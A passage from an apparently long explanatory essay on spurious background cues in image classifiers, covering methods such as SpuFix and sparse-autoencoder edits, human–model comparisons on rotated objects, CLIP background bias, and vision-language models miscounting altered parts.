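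The team computed these gaps for 89 networks, using the ten pictures at each end of each class. Every network did worse overall on the low-ranked pictures, and the classes with large gaps were mostly the same across networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data matters much more than the training method. Because each end has only ten pictures, a single mistake changes a class's gap by 10 percentage points, so the averages are more reliable than any one class's gap.

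Some classes had negative gaps, meaning that accuracy was lower when the spurious cue was present. This happened when the cue was more closely tied to another class. A school bus in snow might be an example.

The two projects got different results for adversarially robust networks. These networks were the least biased in the spuriosity rankings, but in the noise tests, adversarial training lowered a ResNet's average sensitivity to core features from 0.44 to 0.38. Both results could be right because the measures differ. Noise damages edges and textures wherever it falls, while the rankings compare intact photographs with and without a cue. The photographs were also ranked using a robust network's own features.

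Moayeri and colleagues also reduced the gaps by retraining only the final layer on low-ranked pictures, with little loss of accuracy. Their approach can also find cues that nobody was looking for. In the celebrity photographs where blond men are rare, they found features that tied the label for brown hair to brown skin, which, as far as they knew, nobody had reported before. People still had to look at the pictures and recognise the pattern, so the method narrows the search but doesn't entirely remove Adebayo's problem.

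### Splitting a logit into components

Examining features one at a time can turn up duplicates and miss relevant cues. In the robust network behind Salient ImageNet, three of the top five features for "badger" were activated most strongly by the same five pictures, and none of the top five for "hummingbird" picked out a bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of features that vary together within a class.

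They start by multiplying each final feature by its weight for the class. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for picture $x$ and $w_k$ the list of weights for class $k$, then

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the logit, apart from a constant. A feature that the class ignores has a weight near zero and drops out.

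Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which $\psi_k$ varies most across the training pictures of that class. The first direction $v_1$ captures as much of the variation as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on, each at right angles to the others. If $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average, a picture lies this far from it in direction $v_l$:

$$d_l(x) = \sum_j v_{lj}\,\big(\psi_{kj}(x) - \bar\psi_{kj}\big)$$

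Component $l$ then contributes

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = d_l(x)\,\sum_j v_{lj}$$

The sum adds up the entries of $v_l$, which converts the distance into points of logit. The whole logit is then

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

For any picture, a researcher can say how many points each component added to or subtracted from the class's score. For "hummingbird", one component responded to red bird feeders, which are fully visible in about 15% of that class's training pictures.

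To see what a component represents, Neuhaus and colleagues began with a plain grey picture and changed it to increase $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. The hummingbird component produced a feeder with no bird. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose generated pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher then marked a component as spurious if its generated picture mainly showed something other than the object and the training pictures and heatmaps were consistent with this. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

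This is fewer than the 630 in Salient ImageNet because the team used a stricter standard and looked only for harmful features, which can produce the label by themselves. The two searches also found different features. Salient ImageNet listed no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later selected for a test set.

### Photographs with only the scenery

A picture generated from a network's own features might not resemble a real photograph, so the team searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for scenes in which a component was strong but the object was missing. They found that four different networks labelled some bird feeders "hummingbird", some graffiti "freight car" and some eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still chose "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees, so something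 else in the picture had influenced the label more than the bees did.

These are the published examples most similar to the snowplow mistake, at least as Marcus understood it. They are also better evidence than the bus because they involve no strange pose that could explain the mistake instead of the scenery.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 classes and called the result Spurious ImageNet. They score a network by comparing these photographs with ordinary test photographs of the same class. The score for a class is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary photograph gets a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen photograph of the scenery alone:

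$$\text{AUC}_k = P\big(p_k(x_{\text{object}}) > p_k(x_{\text{scenery}})\big)$$

A network that never confused the two would score 1, and one that couldn't tell them apart would score 0.5.

| Network | Training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Standard ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | Standard ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then standard | 0.917 |

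The larger ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including some things that are treated as background in the standard version. For example, it has separate classes for flags and flagpoles, so a network is trained to tell them apart. The same ViT-B scored 0.931 before its final training on the standard classes. Better labels seem to help, as expected if the spurious link comes from the training data, though "flagpole" remained difficult even for these networks.

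The scores are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen, because a photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four chosen networks had already mislabelled it. This makes the test harder than everyday scenes, and perhaps unfairly hard for the robust ResNet-50, which was one of the four.

High scores can also be misleading, because they depend only on how the images rank by confidence. One ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill" but still labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". It scored well because it was even more confident when a quill was present. One network gave the label "puck" to every photograph of ice hockey without a visible puck. Neuhaus and colleagues think it had never learned what a puck looks like, since pucks are tiny or out of sight in many training pictures.

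That last case fits the strong version of Marcus's claim, in which the network lacks the distinction altogether. But the network's other components for "hummingbird" respond to the birds, so it had learned the inherent property as well as the feeder.

### Removing a component

If a component really produces a label, taking it away should change the label. The method Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the components they had marked as spurious, $S_k$, and leaves everything else alone:

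$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

Suppose a feeder adds 3 points to the "hummingbird" logit and the bird's features add 4. SpuFix removes the feeder's 3 points and keeps the bird's 4, without retraining the network.

This raised the robust ResNet-50's average score from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some classes improved far more, such as "bookshop", which went from 0.332 to 0.932, and "flagpole", which went from 0.279 to 0.819. A score below 0.5 means that the network had usually rated the scenery as more like the class than real examples were.

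The team had also used the components to help select the test photographs, which could have made the method look better than it was. To check, the team gathered 30 more photographs without using any network.

| Scenery in the photographs | Wrong label | Before SpuFix | After SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder | "Hummingbird" | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Buildings and canals | "Gondola" | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
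| US flag | "Flagpole" | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Thirty photographs is a small sample, but the average probability of the wrong label also fell sharply, from 0.70 to 0.05 for the flags. Conversely, when the researchers used an image generator to add graffiti but no part of a train to a picture, the robust network's label changed to "freight car". Together, the two edits are much stronger evidence than a heatmap that these features affect the label.

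SpuFix can be transferred to other networks by finding the direction in their features that rises and falls with the original component across the training pictures. The gains were smaller in these networks, with ConvNeXt-L going from 0.803 to 0.819 and the better-trained ViT-B from 0.917 to 0.925. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. These networks had less room to improve, but the match between features is probably also imperfect.

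Class-wise components measure how a picture differs from the class average, so a cue that accompanies nearly every member of a class hardly shows up in them. This is a particular problem for snow. If a visible cue has its own component and always adds 4 points to the logit, its difference from the average is zero in every picture.

| Share of the class's pictures with the cue | Average contribution | Component when the cue is present | Component when it is absent |
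|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, like the bird feeder | 0.6 | +3.4 | −0.6 |
| 90%, as snow might be for snowplows | 3.6 | +0.4 | −3.6 |

SpuFix would remove 3.4 of the feeder's 4 points but only 0.4 of the snow's, because the rest of the snow's points are in the constant. A snow component could still stand out in real pictures, where the amount of snow varies. But anyone searching for the snow should also measure average contributions, as Salient ImageNet does, and compare the bus picture with one that has no snow.

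### Dropping patches and editing sparse features

Covering part of a picture with a grey or noisy patch adds something that was absent from the network's training pictures. Using a vision transformer reduces this problem. It cuts a picture into squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A picture 224 pixels wide and high, cut into 16-pixel squares, becomes 196 tokens. The network can work with fewer, so a researcher can delete the tokens that cover the snow without replacing them.

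*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Saachi Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared blacking out parts of a picture with deleting the corresponding tokens. Blacking out irrelevant parts often pushed a ResNet towards unrelated classes, whereas deleting their tokens affected a vision transformer much less. The tokens have to be deleted before the first layer, because in later layers they carry information from one another. The shape of the empty area can still reveal the vehicle's outline. Inception-v3, the original network, is not a transformer, so this test could show whether a newer network depends on the snow but not whether the original one did.

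Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have applied to vision models more recently, look for features in the layers inside a network. An autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $h$ as a longer list $s$ and then recover $h$ from it. A typical version minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h(s)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second keeps most entries of $s$ at zero, so each picture is described by only a few active entries. Researchers hope that one entry will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as snow, even if the original layer spread it over hundreds of units. They can set that entry to zero, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network on them.

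In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Samuel Stevens and colleagues found an entry that responded to the blue feathers of a blue jay. When they suppressed it, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a related bird without blue feathers. Blue feathers are part of a blue jay, so this example concerns a core feature, but the same edit would work on an entry that responds to scenery.

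*Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Sonia Joseph and colleagues, deals with errors more like the snowplow one. Suppressing selected entries improved a model's results on Waterbirds, a dataset with misleading backgrounds, and on pictures containing misleading words, like the apple labelled "iPod" that Marcus cited in 2022. However, only about 10% to 15% of the entries could be used to steer the model's output. An entry that responds to snow may therefore have no useful effect on the label, so finding one would not be enough to show that it decided the label.

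Edits can also remove too much. A network may represent an object and its usual background in overlapping directions, so that suppressing "snow" also weakens the evidence for a white vehicle. Researchers can check for this by making the same edit on pictures that it shouldn't affect.

### How to diagnose the snowplow label

Inception-v3 and the photograph still exist, so someone could run most of these tests on the original mistake. A natural first test is to compare all the photograph's logits with those for images of upright buses and real snowplows. This would show how far the evidence for "school bus" had fallen and which other labels were close.

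The next step is to split the "snowplow" logit into contributions from single features and from class-wise components, then look at the photographs that most strongly activate the largest ones. Generating pictures from grey would not help, since Inception-v3 is not a robust network. It would help to test the network on photographs of empty snowy roads. If it labeled many of them "snowplow", snow would be a harmful spurious feature for that class. Otherwise, snow might still have added to the score without being enough to decide the label.

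The researcher then edits out the snow's contribution, and the result depends on how large that contribution was. Suppose the logits for the bus were 10 for "snowplow", 7.3 for "garbage truck" and 6 for "school bus", with every other class far behind. These invented numbers give "snowplow" a probability of 0.92, as in the real case.

| Snow's contribution to "snowplow" | "Snowplow" logit without it | New top label | Probability |
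|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 | Snowplow | 0.72 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | Garbage truck | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5 | Garbage truck | 0.73 |

In the real photograph, "snowplow" led every other label by at least 2.4 points, so removing the snow's contribution from this one logit would change the answer only if that contribution was at least 2.4 points. None of the rows produces "school bus". The edit lowers the "snowplow" score without raising the "school bus" score, and a network that can't recognise an overturned bus would give another wrong label. If snow also lowers the "school bus" score, removing the feature from every class would raise that score, so both edits are worth trying.

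Two controls would make the result more convincing. First, removing an equally large contribution unrelated to snow should not have the same effect across many pictures. Second, real snowplows with visible plows should keep their label after the edit. If they lost it, the network would have been relying on snow even when the plow was visible.

Finally, the researcher would photograph new scenes, with the bus upright or overturned and the road snowy or bare. An internal edit can isolate a feature but may disturb the network in unnatural ways. A new photograph avoids that, though it changes the light and reflections along with the snow. If removing the snow lowered the "snowplow" score by similar amounts in both kinds of test, across many buses, the label would be hard to explain without the snow.

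## How people and newer models handle such images

Marcus's argument implies that people would not make the snowplow mistake and that deep learning alone would keep making it. Researchers have since tested people and much larger networks on unusual poses, misleading backgrounds and familiar objects with a part changed.

### Thirty-eight networks and unusual poses

In 2022 Abbas and Deny repeated the rotation experiment with newer networks. Their test was milder than the random search of 2018, because they turned each object about one axis at a time and kept it at one size. They compared each network's accuracy on objects within 10 degrees of upright with its accuracy at all other angles. All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average drop of 29.5.

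Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a network from 2020, had the smallest drop. It had trained on about 300 million pictures as well as ImageNet's 1.2 million, but the number of pictures doesn't fully explain its lead. A smaller network trained in the same way on the same pictures did no better than many networks trained on far fewer, and SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs, didn't beat EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated and slanted copies of its pictures, whereas SWAG's included only crops and mirror images. Rotating a photograph can put a bus on its side, but it can't show the roof or the underside. The networks were weakest when an object had turned 90 degrees in depth.

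Even Noisy Student labelled a tank at 90 degrees as a "shield" and a chair in one pose as a "plow". The backgrounds were plain grey or suited to the object, so snow probably did not contribute to the chair's label.

Networks also do worse when unusual conditions are combined. When the researchers rotated objects about all three axes and changed their size, the best network's accuracy fell to about 75%. For most networks, accuracy on the combined changes was close to the product of the accuracies on each change alone. For example, a network that is right for 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones would be expected to be right for about 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of objects that are both rotated and resized.

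The networks did better on real objects. Their accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower on videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. But these videos rarely show unusual views, like a bicycle from below.

### How people do on rotated objects

Deny and other colleagues then tested people in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 kinds of object without backgrounds, both upright and rotated, and asked 24 people to choose between two labels for each picture. The wrong label came from EfficientNet-L2's predictions. Half the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise meant to interrupt further visual processing. Everyone later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds on average to answer.

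The table also includes five image classifiers and three vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and reply in words. The team tested these 2024 models with the same pairs of labels, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
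| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five on rotated objects | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The choice of pictures favoured people somewhat, because EfficientNet-L2 had mislabelled nearly half of the rotated ones. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on the mislabelled pictures, barely better than guessing. But even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had labelled correctly, they averaged only 80.0%, while people with unlimited time were nearly perfect.

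At 40 milliseconds, people scored about as well as the classifiers but made mistakes on different pictures. The team measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two viewers are right or wrong together with how often chance alone would produce that. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$ and they are right or wrong together on a share $c_{\text{obs}}$ of the pictures, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

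Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the pictures by chance (0.49 + 0.09). If this actually happens on 79% of them, $\kappa$ is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's.

In one example, all the classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs resemble matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People who glimpsed a jellyfish often took it for a lampshade, whereas the classifiers recognised it, apparently from the pattern on its body. These are selected pictures, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the earlier evidence that classifiers depend on local patterns.

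People seem to need extra time to recognise an object in an odd pose. The brain may use that time to gather more evidence, or to pass signals back and forth between visual areas. Inception-v3 does neither, because it runs each picture through its layers only once.

### People use context too

The rotated objects had no scenery, but people do use a scene when there is one. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Biederman briefly showed people photographs of everyday scenes and asked which object had been at a marked spot. They made more mistakes if he had cut up the scene and rearranged the pieces, even when the object was intact and they knew where to look. In *Scene Perception* (1982), Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz drew objects that didn't belong in the scene, were the wrong size or floated in the air. People who saw the drawings for 150 milliseconds missed these objects more often than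 ordinary ones.

An experiment Stephen Palmer published in 1975 is closer to the snowplow mistake. People studied a scene, such as a kitchen, and then saw a single object very briefly. They did worst when the object didn't belong in the scene but looked like something that did, such as a mailbox shaped like a loaf of bread. An overturned bus may likewise be about as bulky as a vehicle people would expect on a snowy road.

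Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba's *The Role of Context in Object Recognition* (2007) shows a blurred street in which people see a car and a pedestrian. The two blobs have the same shape, but one is turned by 90 degrees. Cars don't usually stand on end, so the unusual orientation and the familiar setting together lead people to mistake the turned car for a person.

Hollingworth and Henderson objected in 1998 that experiments like Biederman's partly measure guessing. Someone who glimpsed little more than a kitchen may just pick a likely kitchen object. When Hollingworth and Henderson controlled for guessing, they found no advantage for objects that suited the scene. The dispute is about whether context changes what people see or only what they answer. It matters less for a comparison with the bus, because a classifier's label is only an answer.

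People can also often tell what a network has responded to. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 computer-generated patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, and asked which of two labels the network had given each one. People picked the correct label 74% of the time when the other label came from another picture, and about 61% of the time when it was the network's second-ranked label. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* (2020) that agreement between people and networks varied widely from picture to picture and depended heavily on which labels people could choose from.

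A person can predict a network's mistake without making it. Someone who saw the overturned bus could probably guess that a network had labeled it "snowplow" and still know that it was a bus.

These findings weaken the contrast Marcus draws. People also use scenery to identify objects, and they make similar errors when the view is brief or blurred. They differ from networks when they have a clear view and enough time, because they can look again, notice a row of windows and no plow, and abandon their first impression.

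### Models that learned from captions

Many networks since Inception-v3 have learned from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a snowplow" and choosing the closest match.

CLIP did much better than ImageNet networks on several collections of difficult pictures, but researchers had mostly designed those collections around those networks' faults. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, designed one around CLIP's faults. They took animal photographs from the website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they kept the photographs with the two backgrounds on which one version of CLIP did best and worst. That version recognised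 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass.

They called the collection CounterAnimal and tested other versions of CLIP on it. The training sets in the table are LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and DataComp, which is more carefully filtered. The networks run from smallest to largest.

| CLIP version | Training pictures | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop |
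|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 points |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 points |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 points |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 points |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 points |

The top row exaggerates the problem, because the team used that version to choose the backgrounds. In the other rows, training on five times as many pictures from the same source hardly changed the drop, while a larger network and better-filtered pictures reduced it. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data alone doesn't remove much of the bias. This makes sense if the extra pictures show polar bears on snow as often as the original ones did.

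However, much of the improvement reflects better recognition in general. The error rate of the version in the bottom row nearly doubled, from 10.7% on usual backgrounds to 20.1% on unusual ones. The error rates of the other versions in the table rose by a similar factor, although the best version made far fewer mistakes.

It is also uncertain how much of the drop the background causes, because the two groups contain different photographs of different animals. For example, the original version recognised 87.76% of vultures against the sky and 41.84% in trees, but a vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread and one in a tree doesn't. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that, for some models, background cues cannot be the only cause of the gap. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues more generally that lower accuracy doesn't prove reliance on the background, and higher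 accuracy doesn't prove that a model used the object. It offers a new set of controlled pictures to separate these possibilities.

ImageNet networks were less affected than CLIP by the unusual photographs in CounterAnimal, so those photographs aren't simply harder for every network. CLIP does better on scenery that misleads ImageNet networks, including the bird feeders and flags that Neuhaus and colleagues collected. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists such cues better than classifiers trained on fixed labels, and that larger versions do better still. But CLIP does worse when a word has two meanings, such as "crane", or when a picture contains writing. Training on captions seems to have replaced some contingent associations with others.

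### Familiar objects with a part changed

Unlike CounterAnimal, which changes an object's surroundings, another group of tests changes the object itself, which is closer to Marcus's idea of an inherent property. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals and asked vision-language models how many legs each animal had. The team included Anh Nguyen, who had helped test the school bus.

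| Viewer, in 2025 | Correct count for animals with an extra leg |
|---|---|
| People, after 0.2 seconds | 50.0% |
| People, after 2 seconds | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% |
| o3 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% |
| Moondream-2B, which points to each leg | 74.4% |

The five leading models in the main experiment made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures of familiar subjects. On the altered animals, they gave the normal number of legs 94% of the time. People also made this kind of mistake when they had little time. Their answers matched the normal number 34% of the time after 0.2 seconds and 5% of the time after two seconds.

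These models make a different error from the snowplow mistake. Inception-v3 may have used a contingent association in place of a missing inherent property. The newer models had learned the inherent property, that dogs have four legs, so firmly that they answered from it rather than from the picture. Training does little to correct this, since photographs of five-legged dogs are extremely rare and "four" is almost always right.

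The surroundings contributed to the error. Across all seven kinds of task, which also included altered logos, flags and chessboards, removing or changing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. For a logo, the background could include the whole shoe, so the gain shows that recognising the familiar subject encourages the standard answer, but it does not show that scenery alone has this effect.

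Part of the problem probably arises after the visual stage. The team trained a simple classifier on the output of the visual component of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time. The complete model scored 49.71%, about the same as guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. However, an image generator had edited the five-legged pictures an extra time, so the simple classifier may have detected traces of editing as well as legs.

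*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer models, using 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed the same subject with a normal and an abnormal number of some part, such as ears or wheels. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% and 47.5%. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though these figures use the majority answer of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes.

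Missing parts were the hardest for the models. They wrongly gave the normal number 64% to 67% of the time when the researchers had removed something, such as one of four legs, compared with 22% to 36% when something had been added. A snowplow without its plow is also missing a part, so models that make this error might well report a plow that isn't there, though nobody seems to have tested this.

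These models answered without first reasoning in writing. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for four open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some pictures might be altered raised it by 4.3 points.

### How reliable the best models are now

The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that are easy for people. Some are text only, and others are about pictures, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

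The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time.

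The exam is harder than a random set of easy questions, because at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to get each original question wrong. Even so, the best models now rarely fail on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Other visual tasks remain much harder for models than for people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses puzzles that require scanning a picture, such as counting separate regions or finding shapes that appear only once. In July 2026, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. These puzzles require careful searching more than recognition, so they are weak evidence about overturned buses. Neither exam tests whether a misleading scene changes what a model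 calls an object.

### Whether symbols turned out to be needed

Marcus expected deep learning to need symbols, but the results on unusual poses are evidence against this. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people in 2024, and there is no public evidence that it relied on symbolic rules. That comparison is limited because the model had only two labels to choose from and may have trained on similar pictures, since the 3-D objects were available online. But larger training sets had already narrowed the gap between ordinary classifiers and people in 2022.

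Reasoning models are harder to classify. They work through problems in words, which are symbols in Marcus's sense, but they learn to use words by gradient descent rather than from programmed rules. Some can also write and run computer code, which is plainly symbolic. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that the gains from such tools support his view.

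The tools made little difference with altered pictures. Code can crop and enlarge a picture, but the network still has to recognise what is in it. In 2025, Vo and colleagues found that access to code raised o4-mini's overall accuracy on their tasks from 23.18% to 25.08%. The model used the tools for only about 30% of questions. When it used them on the altered animals, it counted the legs correctly only 8.33% of the time.

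Moondream-2B is better evidence for Marcus. This small model outputs the position of every leg it finds, and the researchers counted the positions. A learned network found the parts and an explicit rule added them up, much like the hybrids Marcus had called for. This combination did far better than much larger models. Molmo-72B, which can also point to parts of an image, gave the right number 90.11% of the time when it pointed, compared with 48.90% overall. The benefit depends on finding the right parts. Moondream-2B scored 1.79% on altered game boards, where the task was to count rows and columns.

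Extra training without such structure helped less. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-3B to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals. The model's accuracy on the altered animals rose from 0% to 34.6%, but the gains for other altered objects were smaller and less consistent. Retraining on adversarial poses similarly helped mostly with the 3-D models used in training.

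Some image classifiers have explicit structure built in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split classification into two steps:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

A network $g$ first scores a list of named properties, and a second function $f$ chooses the label from those scores alone. For vehicles, the list might include a plow blade, a row of windows and an extending ladder. If snow isn't on the list, it can't add directly to the score for "snowplow".

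The team tested concept-bottleneck classifiers on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 properties such as wing colour and beak shape. The classifiers were almost as accurate as an ordinary network. The team then gave each species its own kind of background in training and changed the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got about 63% of the birds wrong, and the concept-bottleneck versions about half.

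That is an improvement, but an error rate of about half shows how much the background still mattered. $g$ can still use scenery to detect the named properties. If every snowplow in training has a blade and stands in snow, the "blade" score can depend on snow, and a wrong score can lead to a wrong label. The bird properties were less vulnerable because several species share each one, so black wings, for example, appeared against several backgrounds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) found that the scores in such models often didn't correspond to the relevant parts of the picture.

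Part-based classifiers deal with this more directly, because their training data show where each part is. Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network to outline an object's parts and a small classifier to name the object from the outlines. The combined model was more accurate than a comparable ResNet-50, harder to fool with small alterations, and better in a test with misleading backgrounds. But someone has to outline the parts in the training pictures, which would be a lot of work for 1,000 classes.

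Named parts are a limited kind of symbol. Unlike Marcus's algebra example, these classifiers don't apply general rules to any value of a variable, so their success supports explicit structure more than it supports his full proposal. They would also still have to recognise the wheels and windows of an overturned bus before they could use them as evidence.
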